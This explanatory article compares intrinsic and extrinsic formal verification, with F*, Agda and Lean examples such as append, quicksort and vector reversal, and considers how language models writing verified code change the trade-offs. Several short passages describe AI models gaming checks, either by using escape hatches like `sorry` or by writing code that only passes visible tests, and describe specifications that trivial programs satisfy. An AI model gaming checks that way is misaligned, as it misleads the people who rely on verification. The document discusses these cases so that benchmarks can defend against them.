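# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Verification of AI-Generated Code

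## What are the intrinsic and extrinsic styles of verification?

Formal verification means proving that a program does what it should on every input, with a proof that a computer can check. This requires a specification of what the program should do, and the two styles differ in where the programmer writes it. In the intrinsic style, the specification is part of the program's type, so the language rejects any program that doesn't meet it. In the extrinsic style, the programmer writes an ordinary program, then states and proves its correctness as a separate theorem. Both styles are decades old, and for most of that time the choice concerned only the few specialists who verified software by hand. Language models now write programs and proofs too, and the style that suits a specialist may not suit a model.

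### Why tests are not enough

Most programmers gain confidence in a program by running it on examples. In *On the reliability of programs*, Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test a computer's multiplication on every possible input. His university's machine multiplied 27-bit numbers, which makes 2^54 possible multiplications. At 2^14 multiplications a second, trying each of them once would take about 30,000 years. Exhaustive testing is still impractical on faster hardware. Two 64-bit numbers, the usual size today, make 2^128 pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years. A function that takes a list has infinitely many possible inputs. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) gives the example of Shellshock, a security hole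 in the Unix command shell Bash that went undiscovered for 25 years.

A proof can cover all inputs at once because it relies on the program's structure instead of sample runs. It needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do. For a function that sorts a list, the specification requires that the result be in ascending order and have the same elements as the input. Without the second requirement, which is easy to forget, a function that always returns the empty list would count as a correct sort. Many specifications take the form of a contract, with a precondition (what must hold when someone calls the function) and a postcondition (what the function guarantees on return).

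A proof checker is a program that takes the code, the specification and the proof, and accepts or rejects them. Checkers differ in how much of the proof they find automatically. In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), the user supplies the steps or calls procedures that search for them, and a small component called the kernel rechecks every finished proof. F* and Dafny rely on an SMT solver for most of the work. An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides many logical formulas about numbers, arrays and the like. The trusted base is everything that must be free of error for "accepted" to mean "correct". F*'s trusted base includes F* itself and its solver, Z3, as "A Capsule Summary of F*" acknowledges.

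Most checkers also have escape hatches, features that make them accept a statement without proof. The best-known one in Lean is `sorry`, which stands in for an unwritten proof. It is useful during development but provides no assurance in a finished program.

### How a type can state a theorem

A type classifies a value, for example as an integer, text, or a list of integers. Programming languages use types to reject errors such as dividing a number by a list, but in most languages types rule out little else. A function that sorts a list of numbers has the same type as one that discards half the list, because both take a list of numbers and return a list of numbers.

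Some languages also allow dependent types, which are types that mention values. In F*, `vec a n` is the type of lists of exactly `n` elements of type `a`, and a function that joins a `vec a n` and a `vec a m` can have the result type `vec a (n + m)`. `vec` is also an indexed data type, meaning that its constructors, the operations that build its values, track a property, in this case length. The empty list has length 0 and each added element raises the length by one, so nobody can build a `vec a 3` with four elements.

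A refinement type is an ordinary type with a logical condition attached. The F* type `i:nat{i < n}` contains the natural numbers below `n`, and a lookup function that accepts only such an index cannot read past the end of a list of length `n`. Rocq has a similar kind of type, which pairs a value with a proof about it. A short introduction to Coq uses one as the result type of a sorting function, so the function can return only a sorted list with the same elements as the input.

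Types that mention values can state theorems. Under what logicians call "propositions as types", each proposition corresponds to a type, and each proof of the proposition corresponds to a program of that type. Proving "if A then B", for example, means writing a function that turns any evidence for A into evidence for B.

In F*, a lemma, which is a proved statement for use in other proofs, is written as a function. One example in *Lemmas and proofs by induction*, a chapter of the language's online textbook, takes a number `x` and returns `()`, a dummy value that contains no data. Its result type attaches the condition `factorial x > 0` to this value. A function of that type can exist only if the condition holds for every `x` it accepts. To prove the condition for `x`, the function calls itself on `x - 1`, so the recursion is a proof by induction. F* also checks that the recursion ends, since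 otherwise the argument would be circular.

### One function, two styles

The smallest useful comparison is a function that joins two lists. Here it is in F*, in the intrinsic style:

```
let rec append (#a:Type) (xs ys:list a)
  : zs:list a { length zs = length xs + length ys }
  = match xs with
    | [] -> ys
    | x :: rest -> x :: append rest ys
```

The second line specifies that the result `zs` is a list whose length is the sum of the two input lengths. The remaining lines are the program, which F* checks case by case. If `xs` is empty, the function returns `ys`, and the condition becomes `length ys = 0 + length ys`. If `xs` starts with an element `x`, the function puts `x` in front of the result of the recursive call. The function's type guarantees that this result has `length rest + length ys` elements. Including `x` adds one to both sides of the equation, so the condition holds.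 The programmer writes no proof, because the program's recursion serves as the induction and the solver handles the arithmetic.

The extrinsic version has two parts:

```
let rec app (#a:Type) (xs ys:list a) : list a
  = match xs with
    | [] -> ys
    | x :: rest -> x :: app rest ys

let rec app_length (#a:Type) (xs ys:list a)
  : Lemma (length (app xs ys) = length xs + length ys)
  = match xs with
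    | [] -> ()
    | _ :: rest -> app_length rest ys
```

The type of `app` specifies only that it returns a list, so F* would also accept a definition that dropped `xs`. The lemma `app_length` proves the length property separately, and its body recurses on the list in the same way as `app`. The empty list needs no explicit proof, and for a longer list the recursive call on `rest` supplies the induction hypothesis. The programmer has to keep two recursions consistent, whereas the intrinsic version has only one. In return, `app` is ordinary functional code, and someone can add more lemmas about it later without changing it.

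The difference between the intrinsic and extrinsic styles disappears by the time the program runs, because compilation removes proofs and ghost code (code that exists only for the proof). This step is called erasure. For example, the F* home page shows the OCaml code that F* produces from an intrinsic append, which is an ordinary append without the length condition.

Both versions also give the same weak guarantee, which covers the length of the result but not the order of its elements. A function that puts `ys` before `xs` satisfies the intrinsic type, and one could prove the length lemma about it as well.

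The textbook calls the choice between the two styles a matter of taste and convenience, and suggests types for generally useful properties and lemmas for more specific ones. For example, one user of its factorial function may need the fact that `factorial x > x` when `x` exceeds 2, and another may need the fact that `factorial x > 2 * x` when `x` exceeds 3. A type that listed every such fact would soon be unreadable.

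Some properties are harder to prove in the intrinsic style. Reversing a list twice gives back the original list, and a refinement type in F* can express this. But F* rejects the usual definition of `reverse` at that type, because the proof takes two inductions and F* can't perform either automatically. The textbook proves the property with two lemmas instead. So a program whose main guarantee is in its type may still need extrinsic lemmas, and the two styles often appear in the same file.

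### Where the words come from

In programming language theory, the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" were first used for two views of how a program's meaning relates to its type. Reynolds (2000) says in *The Meaning of Types* that he had recently coined the terms for these much older views, which he associates with the logicians Alonzo Church and Haskell Curry. His example is the function that returns its argument unchanged. On the intrinsic view, only programs with a valid type have meanings, and the same text has a different meaning at each type, such as the identity function on integers or the identity function on truth values. On the extrinsic view, the text has a single meaning whatever its type, and a type is a claim that this meaning has some property.

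In verification, the same contrast applies to correctness, which is either part of what the program is or a further fact about it. *Deriving Dependently-Typed OOP from First Principles* (Binder, Skupin and colleagues, 2024) describes intrinsic verification as defining a data structure or algorithm together with its correctness proofs, with the length-indexed list as the standard example. It describes the extrinsic approach as keeping objects separate from their specifications.

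The Rocq literature has its own names for the two styles. Bertot and Castéran (2015), in *Le Coq’ Art (V8)*, distinguish a function with a "strong specification", whose type relates the result to the input, from one with a "weak specification" and companion lemmas. The names are slightly misleading because they describe only the type, not how much the programmer has proved. An answer on the Rocq forum, in *Strong specification of haskell's Replicate function*, shows this with a function that builds a list of `n` copies of `x`. The weak version has an ordinary type and two lemmas, one stating that the list has length `n` and the other that every element equals `x`. The strong version puts the same two statements in its result type.

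Bertot and Castéran also developed division on binary numbers in both styles and found them equally easy. This is a single case study by two experts working by hand, but it suggests that neither style started with a clear advantage.

A third phrase, "correct by construction", causes more confusion because it originally described a way of working. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, Dijkstra argued against writing a program first and proving it afterwards, because that only adds to the programmer's burden. He wanted program and proof to "grow hand in hand", with the structure of a convincing proof guiding the structure of the program. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (2022) describes the method that grew out of this idea. The developer starts with a precondition and a postcondition and refines them into code one step at a time, using rules whose conditions preserve correctness.

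Chlipala, in *Week 9* of a university course on Rocq, contrasts "classical program verification", where one writes a program, then its specification, then a proof, with dependent types, which merge the three activities into one phase. Still, the order of work doesn't determine where the specification goes. A programmer can develop a plain function and its separate theorem side by side, or add a precise type to old code. Papers about AI often use "correct by construction" more broadly, for any program that comes with a proof, so the phrase in a title rarely shows which style the work uses.

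### What changes when a model writes the code

Bursuc and colleagues coined the term "vericoding" for using a language model to write both a program and a proof that it meets a given formal specification. They intended it as the opposite of vibe coding, where a model writes code from a description in ordinary language and nobody proves anything about the result.

The benchmark gives the model a specification and any definitions the specification relies on. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The task file defines what a valid list of digits is and which number it represents. The specification requires that, for valid inputs, the output be valid and represent the sum. The model must write the addition function, the proof, and any helper functions and lemmas it needs. In the Lean version, the function and the theorem about it are separate items, while in Verus,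 a verifier for Rust, the contract is attached to the function and the proof steps are mixed in with the code.

A script puts the model's text into the gaps in the file and searches it for known ways of cheating, such as `sorry`. Then the checker runs. If anything fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, with up to five attempts on most tasks. Some Lean tasks also have unit tests, which are hidden from the model because it could otherwise easily write code that does little more than pass them.

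The specification may come from a person or from another model. A model translated many of the benchmark's specifications from Python problems, library documentation or another verification language. F*'s home page recommends a similar division of labour for everyday work, in which the user chooses the goal and reviews the specification, an AI agent proposes code and proofs, and F* checks them. It also warns that a successful check covers only the stated contract, and that a human still has to review the intent and the assumptions.

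Under this arrangement, old arguments about a programmer's convenience are somewhat weaker, and four criteria matter more. There is little direct evidence on these criteria because almost no experiment changes the verification style while keeping the language, task and model fixed.

The two styles can be compared on generation, which covers how often a model produces a program and proof that pass, and how much it must redo when the requirements change. An intrinsic type constrains the model from the first line, whereas a separate theorem lets it finish the program before attempting the proof. The styles can also be compared on checking, which covers the size of the trusted base, the escape hatches that a script must look for, and how long a check takes.

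A reviewer who trusts the checker can skip the proofs but not the specification. An intrinsic specification is in the function's signature, while extrinsic theorems may be scattered over several files. A missing extrinsic theorem also triggers no error, so F* accepts `app` even if nobody states `app_length`.

The last criterion is resistance to specification gaming, which means satisfying the formal specification, or the checker, without doing what was wanted. The append that swaps its two lists is a harmless example. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their own benchmark and found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. A model had lost part of the meaning when translating some of them, and the human author had left something out of others.

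## How does one program look when it is verified each way?

Joining two lists shows little about the two styles, because the SMT solver proves each case without help. Sorting is harder and requires lemmas. *Case Study*, another chapter of F*'s online textbook, verifies the same sorting program first extrinsically and then intrinsically.

### Quicksort with a separate proof

Quicksort takes the first element of a list as the pivot and divides the other elements into those below the pivot and those at or above it. It sorts both groups by the same method and puts the pivot between them. Given `[3; 1; 4; 2]`, it takes 3 as the pivot, splits the rest into `[1; 2]` and `[4]`, and ends with `[1; 2; 3; 4]`. In F*:

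```
let rec sort (xs:list int)
  : Tot (list int) (decreases (length xs))
  = match xs with
    | [] -> []
    | pivot :: rest ->
      let hi, lo = partition ((<=) pivot) rest in
      append (sort lo) (pivot :: sort hi)
```

`Tot` marks a function that always returns a result, and the `decreases` clause gives a quantity that shrinks with every recursive call, here the length of the list. `(<=) pivot` tests whether the pivot is less than or equal to a given element. `partition` returns the elements that pass as `hi` and the others as `lo`.

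The type of `sort` guarantees only that it returns a list of integers, but even this extrinsic version needs a proof of a small intrinsic property. F* accepts the recursion only if `lo` and `hi` are shorter than `xs`, so the textbook gives `partition` a refined result type, which guarantees that the lengths of its two output lists add up to the length of its input. That type leaves out everything else about `partition`, such as that the elements of `hi` pass the test, because `sort` can run without it.

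The specification uses two ordinary functions. `sorted m` is true if the list `m` is in ascending order, and `mem i xs` is true if `i` occurs in `xs`. For every list `xs`, the result of `sort xs` must be in ascending order and have the same members as `xs` (though not necessarily the same number of copies of each). The proof needs three auxiliary lemmas:

- `partition_mem`: every element of `hi` passes the test, no element of `lo` does, and the two lists together have the same members as the input.
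- `sorted_concat`: if two lists are in ascending order, with everything in the first below the pivot and everything in the second at or above it, then joining them with the pivot in the middle gives a list in ascending order.
- `append_mem`: an element is in a joined list exactly when it is in one of the two parts.

The main lemma combines them:

```
let rec sort_correct (xs:list int)
  : Lemma (ensures (let m = sort xs in
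                    sorted m /\ (forall i. mem i xs = mem i m)))
          (decreases (length xs))
  = match xs with
    | [] -> ()
    | pivot :: rest ->
      let hi, lo = partition ((<=) pivot) rest in
      sort_correct hi;
      sort_correct lo;
      partition_mem ((<=) pivot) rest;
      append_mem (sort lo) (pivot :: sort hi);
      sorted_concat (sort lo) (sort hi) pivot
```

The proof has the same structure as the program. It distinguishes the same two cases, partitions the same list and makes recursive calls on the same two parts. The recursive calls to `sort_correct` serve as the induction hypothesis, establishing that the smaller lists returned by the recursive calls to `sort` are in order and have the right members.

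The remaining lines use that hypothesis. `partition_mem` establishes which side of the pivot each element belongs on. Because `sort lo` and `sort hi` have the same members as `lo` and `hi`, this meets the precondition of `sorted_concat`, which shows that the whole result is in order. `append_mem` shows that no members were lost or added.

When such a proof fails, the programmer can insert assertions to see what the solver can prove at each point. F* checks assertions before the program runs and omits them from the compiled code. The textbook has a version of `sort_correct` with an assertion after almost every step. If someone moves the assertion about `lo` above the recursive call on `lo`, F* rejects it, because the fact comes from that call.

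### Quicksort with the proof inside

Since the lemma repeats the program, the textbook merges the two:

```
let rec sort_intrinsic (xs:list int)
  : Tot (m:list int { sorted m /\ (forall i. mem i xs = mem i m) })
        (decreases (length xs))
  = match xs with
    | [] -> []
    | pivot :: rest ->
      let hi, lo = partition (fun x -> pivot <= x) rest in
      partition_mem (fun x -> pivot <= x) rest;
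      append_mem (sort_intrinsic lo) (pivot :: sort_intrinsic hi);
      sorted_concat (sort_intrinsic lo) (sort_intrinsic hi) pivot;
      append (sort_intrinsic lo) (pivot :: sort_intrinsic hi)
```

The statement of the lemma is now the result type of the function. The type of `sort_intrinsic lo` guarantees that the returned list is in order and has the members of `lo`. That guarantee is the induction hypothesis, so the separate calls to `sort_correct` disappear, along with the second case distinction and the second partition. The hard part of the proof is unchanged, because the programmer still has to think of the same three auxiliary lemmas and call them with the right arguments.

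Taken literally, the merged program would be very slow. It sorts each part three times, twice only to pass the result to a lemma. But a lemma always finishes, has no side effects and returns only `()`, so erasure can remove the call together with its arguments. Slightly tidied, the OCaml code that it produces is:

```
let rec sort_intrinsic xs =
  match xs with
  | [] -> []
  | pivot :: rest ->
    let (hi, lo) = partition (fun x -> pivot <= x) rest in
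    append (sort_intrinsic lo) (pivot :: sort_intrinsic hi)
```

This is the plain `sort` with the test written differently. The merged version uses the anonymous function `fun x -> pivot <= x`, which means the same as `(<=) pivot` and is easier to read. The textbook avoids the anonymous function in the extrinsic version because it breaks the proof there.

The failure occurs because F*'s translation of the program into the solver's logic loses some information about anonymous functions. The translation is needed because F* programs can pass functions to other functions, which the solver's logic doesn't support directly. When `fun x -> pivot <= x` appears once in `sort` and once in `sort_correct`, the solver can't prove that the two are the same function. It therefore can't prove that `sort xs` equals `append (sort lo) (pivot :: sort hi)` for the `lo` and `hi` in the lemma, and the rest of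 the proof depends on that equation. With `(<=) pivot`, the name `<=` appears in both places, so the solver can match them. In the merged version, all copies of the anonymous function are in the same scope, where the translation treats them as identical.

This is a weakness of F*'s translation that not all checkers share. In Lean, two anonymous functions with the same body count as equal, according to *Pitfalls of Programming with Dependent Types*, a chapter of an online Lean textbook. Still, a separate proof always has to reconstruct the program's intermediate values from outside the program, and a correct program can fail verification because the checker doesn't recognise them.

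### Converting one version into the other

The two versions of quicksort contain the same information, and this is true in general. Let `A` be the type of inputs, `B` the type of outputs, and `P x y` the statement that `y` is an acceptable output for `x`. An intrinsic program is a function `h` that maps each `x:A` to an element of `{y:B | P x y}`. An extrinsic program is a plain function `f` from `A` to `B` and a proof `g` of `∀x. P x (f x)`, meaning that the output of `f` is acceptable for every input.

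Rijke (2022), in *Introduction to Homotopy Type Theory*, proves that these are equivalent. In this setting, an element of `{y:B | P x y}` is a pair, made up of a value `y` and a proof of `P x y`. The conversions take the pairs apart or put them together:

```
from h to f and g:    f x = first (h x)      g x = second (h x)
from f and g to h:    h x = (f x, g x)
```

Converting in either direction and then back returns the original, though one of the two round trips needs the principle that functions are equal if they agree on every input. Logicians sometimes call the theorem the type-theoretic principle of choice. By the axiom of choice, if every `x` has some acceptable `y`, then there is a function that picks one for each `x`. Here the function can be defined without assuming the axiom, because the evidence that an acceptable `y` exists already includes the `y`.

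F* needs even less machinery because its refinement types don't contain pairs. As F*'s *Interfacing with an SMT solver* explains, F* asks the solver whether the condition holds and never builds a proof object. The number 17 can therefore have the types `int`, `nat` and `x:int{x = 17}` at the same time. For quicksort, the conversions are short:

```
(* extrinsic to intrinsic *)
let sort_typed (xs:list int)
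  : m:list int { sorted m /\ (forall i. mem i xs = mem i m) }
  = sort_correct xs; sort xs

(* intrinsic to extrinsic *)
let sort_plain (xs:list int) : list int = sort_intrinsic xs

let sort_plain_correct (xs:list int)
  : Lemma (sorted (sort_plain xs) /\
           (forall i. mem i xs = mem i (sort_plain xs)))
  = ()
```

`sort_typed` calls the lemma and then returns the plain result, which the solver now accepts at the stronger type. In the other direction, `sort_plain` drops the guarantee from its type, and the lemma recovers it from the type of `sort_intrinsic` with an empty proof.

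These wrappers change what a caller sees, but `sort_plain` still depends on a function full of proof steps. Making the source code readable means moving those steps out by hand. *Who subtypes subtyped definitions?*, a Lean programmer's blog post, describes doing this for a circuit design. The programmer had used subtypes, Lean's version of refinement types, because they made it easier to carry the proofs along during early development. The subtypes then had to be removed to make the definitions fit for review.

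One example in the post is a function that keeps only the even numbers in a list. The intrinsic version returns the new list with a proof that all its elements are even. The extrinsic version moves that proof into a separate theorem, and the change is almost mechanical. The theorem goes through the same cases as the function, and it calls itself wherever the function used the proof from its own recursive call.

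The conversion is harder if the function has an accumulator, an extra argument that holds the even numbers found so far. The intrinsic version also takes a proof that everything in the accumulator is even, since otherwise it couldn't guarantee anything about the result. For the extrinsic version, the obvious theorem is about a call that starts with an empty accumulator. Induction can't prove this theorem directly, because the accumulator may no longer be empty after one step. The theorem has to cover every accumulator that contains only even numbers, including the empty one. The author tried hard to avoid this more general theorem before seeing why it was necessary. The intrinsic version requires the same condition as an argument from the start, but in the extrinsic version it is easy to miss until the induction fails.

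### Properties that involve several calls

The equivalence covers specifications of the form `P x (f x)`, which relate one input to its own output. Some useful properties don't have this form. One is the double-reversal property from the previous section, `reverse (reverse l) = l`. It mentions two calls, and the second call's input is the first call's output. A refinement on the result of `reverse` can't express this in the usual way, because it would have to mention the function that the programmer is still defining. F* does allow a condition on the function as a whole:

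```
val reverse (#a:Type) : f:(list a -> list a){forall xs. f (f xs) == xs}
```

But F* rejects the usual definition at this type. That definition reverses `hd :: tl` by reversing `tl` and adding `hd` at the end. To reverse the result again, one needs to know what `reverse` does to a list with an extra element at the end, while the definition only covers an element at the front. The missing fact needs an induction of its own:

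```
let rec snoc_cons (#a:Type) (l:list a) (h:a)
  : Lemma (reverse (append l [h]) == h :: reverse l)
  = match l with
    | [] -> ()
    | _ :: tl -> snoc_cons tl h
```

With this lemma, the main proof is a short calculation for each non-empty list:

```
reverse (reverse (hd :: tl))
  == reverse (append (reverse tl) [hd])    by the definition
  == hd :: reverse (reverse tl)            by snoc_cons
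  == hd :: tl                              by the induction hypothesis
```

`snoc_cons` is a lemma about `reverse`, so it ordinarily comes after the definition of `reverse` and has no obvious place inside it. A wrapper could give `reverse` the refined type once both lemmas exist, but by then the extrinsic proof is complete.

Lemmas of this kind also help prove other lemmas. F*'s chapter on lemmas proves that two lists with the same reversal must be the same list. A direct proof needs two more recursive lemmas. The shorter proof reverses the two equal reversals again, which gives equal results, and then uses the double-reversal lemma to show that these results are the original lists.

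A property that mentions two functions can still fit the intrinsic pattern. The same chapter has a faster `rev` with an accumulator and an exercise to prove that `rev l == reverse l`. This property fits because `reverse` already exists and only one call to `rev` is involved. A result type can also be detailed enough to imply properties of several calls. If it specifies the length of the reversed list and the element at every position, the double-reversal property follows from the type alone, though someone still has to state and prove it as a lemma.

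### Inputs the function should never receive

Sometimes a precondition can move into the theorem without any change to the program. In one of the blog post's examples, a function takes a number greater than 4 and a proof that it is, and returns the number's double with a proof that the double is also greater than 4. The plain version doubles any number, and the theorem applies only to numbers greater than 4. The theorem still needs a condition on the input, since the double of 1 is only 2.

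Doubling makes sense for every number, but looking up the element at position `i` of a list does not. F*'s *Length-indexed Lists* writes the lookup with the precondition in the argument's type:

```
let rec get (#a:Type) (i:nat) (l:list a { i < length l }) : a
  = let hd :: tl = l in
    if i = 0 then hd
    else get (i - 1) tl
```

The second line assumes that the list has a first element. F* accepts this because no natural number is less than 0, so `i < length l` rules out the empty list. The programmer doesn't have to write code for that case.

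Without the precondition, `get` must also return something for the empty list. It can't construct an element, because `a` could be any type, including one with no values. Usually it either returns an optional value, which is `Some x` or `None`, or takes a default from the caller. A separate lemma can then state that the result is `Some x` whenever `i < length l`. The conversion here changes the program as well as the position of the proof, because the plain version has an extra case and its callers have to handle `None` or use the lemma to show that it won't occur.

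F* rejects a call to the intrinsic `get` if the index might be too large. It accepts the same call to the version with a default, so the program may continue with a meaningless value.

A programmer can avoid this by keeping the precondition in the type and proving only the postcondition in a lemma. The equivalence still holds, with `A` as the type of permitted inputs. The lemma `sorted_concat` also mixes the two styles. The refinement types of its two list arguments require the lists to be in ascending order, and a separate precondition constrains their position relative to the pivot.

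### Facts that someone needs later

The two styles contain equivalent information only when the specification is fixed. People often discover later that they need another fact about a function, as with the factorial facts in the previous section. Adding that fact to the intrinsic type changes the function's signature for every caller. They can instead leave the type unchanged and prove the fact in a separate lemma, which mixes the two styles.

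The disadvantage of proving facts separately is that the value's type doesn't include them. In a discussion among Lean users, Lhr (2026) considered a function `f` that accepts only even integers and returns its input unchanged. Another participant had recommended giving such functions a plain return type, so that programmers can decide afterwards which facts to prove about the result. Lhr pointed out that `f 2` then works but `f (f 2)` fails. The inner call returns 2, but its type is just "integer", so Lean has no proof that the outer call's input is even. The programmer has to supply that proof each time they combine functions with such requirements.

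A fact that nearly every caller needs is therefore a good candidate for the type. The textbook has an exercise on `find`, which returns the first element of a list that passes a test, or `None` if there isn't one. The reader chooses whether to prove intrinsically or extrinsically that the returned element passes the test, and the textbook gives both solutions. The intrinsic solution needs only the type and the program, while the extrinsic one adds a lemma that repeats the recursion. Most code that calls `find` presumably relies on the returned element passing the test, so the type seems the better place for that fact.

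### When the data type carries the property

In all these examples, the data are ordinary lists or numbers with conditions attached. An indexed data type, such as the vector type `vec a n` from the previous section, builds the property into the data. The checker then has to confirm that the lengths match whenever it compares an expression's type with the expected type, which can be surprisingly difficult.

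Agda, a dependently typed language and proof assistant, shows the problem clearly. Swierstra (2022), in *A well-known representation of monoids*, joins two vectors like this:

```
vappend : Vec a n → Vec a m → Vec a (n + m)
vappend Nil           v = v
vappend (Cons x rest) v = Cons x (vappend rest v)
```

Agda accepts this without a proof because the program and Agda's addition recurse in the same way. Addition recurses on the first number, with the rules `0 + m = m` and `(n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1`. If the first vector is empty, the result must have length `0 + m`, which Agda simplifies to `m`, the length of `v`. Otherwise, the result must have length `(n + 1) + m`, and `Cons` builds a vector of length `(n + m) + 1`, which is identical by the second rule.

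Reversing a vector is less convenient. The simplest method repeatedly adds elements at the end, which takes time proportional to the square of the length. The standard improvement moves elements one by one to the front of an accumulator, so that `[1, 2, 3]` and `[]` become `[2, 3]` and `[1]`, then `[3]` and `[2, 1]`, and finally `[]` and `[3, 2, 1]`:

```
revAcc : Vec a n → Vec a m → Vec a (n + m)
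revAcc Nil           acc = acc
revAcc (Cons x rest) acc = revAcc rest (Cons x acc)
```

Agda rejects the last line. The recursive call returns a vector of length `n + (m + 1)`, while the type requires `(n + m) + 1`. The two are equal for all numbers, but Agda simplifies addition using only the first argument, and no rule applies when that argument is a variable such as `n`.

The Lean textbook explains this as a difference between two kinds of equality. The checker establishes definitional equality by computation and applies it automatically. Propositional equality needs a proof, which the programmer must use explicitly to change one type into another. Whether an equation is definitional depends on details that normally don't matter, such as which argument a function recurses on. Lean's addition recurses on its second argument, so even joining two vectors fails to type-check until the programmer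 supplies proofs that `0 + k = k` and `(n + 1) + k = (n + k) + 1`. Replacing one definition of addition with another that always gives the same answers can therefore break a program that uses addition in a type.

An obvious way to repair `revAcc` is to prove by induction that `n + (m + 1)` equals `(n + m) + 1` and use the proof to convert the vector's type. Swierstra first tries a different definition of addition, `addAcc`, that follows the recursion of `revAcc`. The function then passes the check, but the finished reversal has length `addAcc n Zero` instead of `n`. Its type still has to be converted, and that conversion complicates every later proof about the function.

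Even stating a theorem can be difficult. Appending an empty vector to a vector `xs` doesn't change `xs`, but in Agda the two sides of the equation `xs ++ [] ≡ xs` have lengths `n + 0` and `n`. The types differ, so the equation is not well typed.

Swierstra finds a way to write the fast reversal without length proofs by representing each number as a function that adds that number. Addition then becomes function composition, and the necessary equations hold by computation. But some of the effort moves from the program to the proofs about it, because proving that the fast reversal gives the same result as the slow one requires a special version of `vappend` that uses the new representation.

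F* sends the same kind of equation to the SMT solver. *Length-indexed Lists* has a function that splits a vector at position `i`, collecting the first part in an accumulator and reversing it at the end. When `j` elements remain to be moved, the accumulator has length `i - j`. Each step requires that `(i - j) + 1` equal `i - (j - 1)`, and the solver proves this without help from the programmer. The difficulty therefore depends on how a language compares types, and intrinsic verification doesn't always involve it. Even so, the chapter calls vectors "probably not worth it", because a list with a refinement on its length does the same job in F*.

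Although it documents a vector library, Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Vectors.Vector* also recommends an ordinary list bundled with a proof of its length, and uses reversal to show why. The library's own vector reversal needs a special definition of addition and mixes computation with steps that rewrite types. The bundled version packages the existing `rev` for lists with a one-line proof that `rev` preserves length. This again converts extrinsic verification into intrinsic verification. Callers get a reversal whose type guarantees the length, and most lemmas about ordinary lists still apply to it.

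## What do Agda, Liquid Haskell, F*, Dafny and Lean put in types and what in theorems?

Rocq's advice to prove facts about an ordinary list and then package them with the list is one way to combine the two styles. Agda, Liquid Haskell, F*, Dafny and Lean also combine them, in different proportions. The differences come partly from habit and partly from how each language finds proofs. Much of the rest arises because a separate theorem requires a program whose body the logic can unfold.

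### Why some programs can't have a separate theorem

The lemma `app_length` gives the length of `app xs ys`, the list made by joining `xs` and `ys`. To prove it, F* has to unfold `app xs ys`, which means replacing it with the body of `app`. This makes sense only if `app xs ys` stands for one definite value, as an expression in mathematics does. A lot of ordinary code fails this condition because it changes memory or may run forever.

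F* allows functions that may run forever and marks their result types with `Dv`, for "divergence". Swamy, Martínez and Rastogi (2024), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in F*, the book form of the online textbook, use the Collatz sequence as an example. It starts from a positive number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats until it reaches 1. From 6 it continues with 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. When they wrote, nobody knew whether the sequence reaches 1 from every starting number, so nobody could prove that `collatz` always returns:

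```
let step (n:pos) : pos
  = if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

let rec collatz (n:pos) : Dv (list pos)
  = match n with
    | 1 -> [1]
    | _ -> n :: collatz (step n)
```

Whenever the function does return, its list ends in 1. But F* rejects a lemma to that effect:

```
val collatz_property (n:pos)
  : Lemma (Cons? (collatz n) /\ last (collatz n) = 1)
```

`Cons?` tests whether a list is non-empty. F* rejects the statement before any proof begins, because it treats `collatz n` as a list, and for some `n` there may be no such list. The only place left for the property is the function's own type:

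```
val collatz_typed (n:pos)
  : Dv (result:list pos { Cons? result /\ last result == 1 })
```

F* accepts this type for a function with the same body as `collatz`, and checks it one step at a time. If `n` is 1, the function returns `[1]`, which ends in 1. Otherwise it puts `n` in front of a list that, by the type of the recursive call, already ends in 1. This argument doesn't use the value of `collatz n`. The guarantee is weaker than that of a terminating function because it applies only if the function returns. Swamy and colleagues show that a function that only calls itself can also have such a type.

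F* can't simply let functions like `collatz` into its logic. As F*'s *Proofs of termination* explains, a function `loop` whose body is `loop x` could then have the result type `False`, and since programs are proofs, it would prove a false statement. *Combining Proofs and Programs in a Dependently Typed Language* (Casinghino, Sjöberg and Weirich, 2014) says that most dependently typed languages either require every expression to terminate, as Agda and Coq do, or allow infinite loops and are inconsistent as logics, as Haskell is. The paper's own design combines a logic in which everything terminates with a programming language in which it need not. F* makes a similar division with `Dv`.

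Code that changes memory causes a different difficulty. If `next ()` adds one to a counter and returns the new number, two calls give different results, so a formula can't treat `next ()` as a value. *Dijkstra Monads for Free* (2016) points out that running such code inside a logic may not be meaningful, and that F* and two other systems, Ynot and HTT, therefore supported only intrinsic proofs about it. A contract in the type avoids this by relating memory before the call to memory after it.

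Stateful code that terminates can avoid this limitation, because one can view it as a pure function that takes the whole memory as an extra argument and returns the changed memory along with its result. *A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (2017) describes an F* operator, `reify`, that makes this pure function available to the logic, so that a separate lemma can unfold it. The operator is needed because an intrinsic proof about a stateful F* program covers only one run of one program. The paper's example is a lemma relating two summing functions, a property that neither function's type could state. A comparison of two stateful programs therefore has to be a separate lemma, unlike the property of the Collatz function, which has to go in the function's type.

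### Agda

Agda programmers often build the specification into the data. Here is a function that returns the first element of a vector, where `Succ n` is the number after `n`:

```
head : Vec a (Succ n) → a
head (Cons x rest) = x
```

There is no case for `Nil`, and Agda doesn't ask for one. `Nil` has length `Zero`, which is never the successor of another number. This is dependent pattern matching, in which each case gives the checker information about the index as well as the data. Looking up an element at any position works the same way, if the position has an indexed type too. `Fin n` is a type whose values represent the numbers below `n`:

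```
FZero : Fin (Succ n)
FSucc : Fin n → Fin (Succ n)

lookup : Vec a n → Fin n → a
lookup (Cons x rest) FZero     = x
lookup (Cons x rest) (FSucc i) = lookup rest i
```

Neither constructor can build a value of `Fin Zero`, so an empty vector has no valid positions and again needs no case. In the last line, the position `i` has type `Fin m`, where `m` is the length of `rest`, so the recursive call can't go out of bounds.

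F* also lets the programmer omit the case for an empty vector. It assumes that the vector equals `Nil`, and the SMT solver finds that this contradicts the condition `i < n` on the position. Agda compares the constructors in the types and computes where it can, without calling a solver, and leaves everything else to the programmer. A programmer who doesn't yet know how to finish a definition can leave a hole in it, and Agda displays the type that the missing piece must have.

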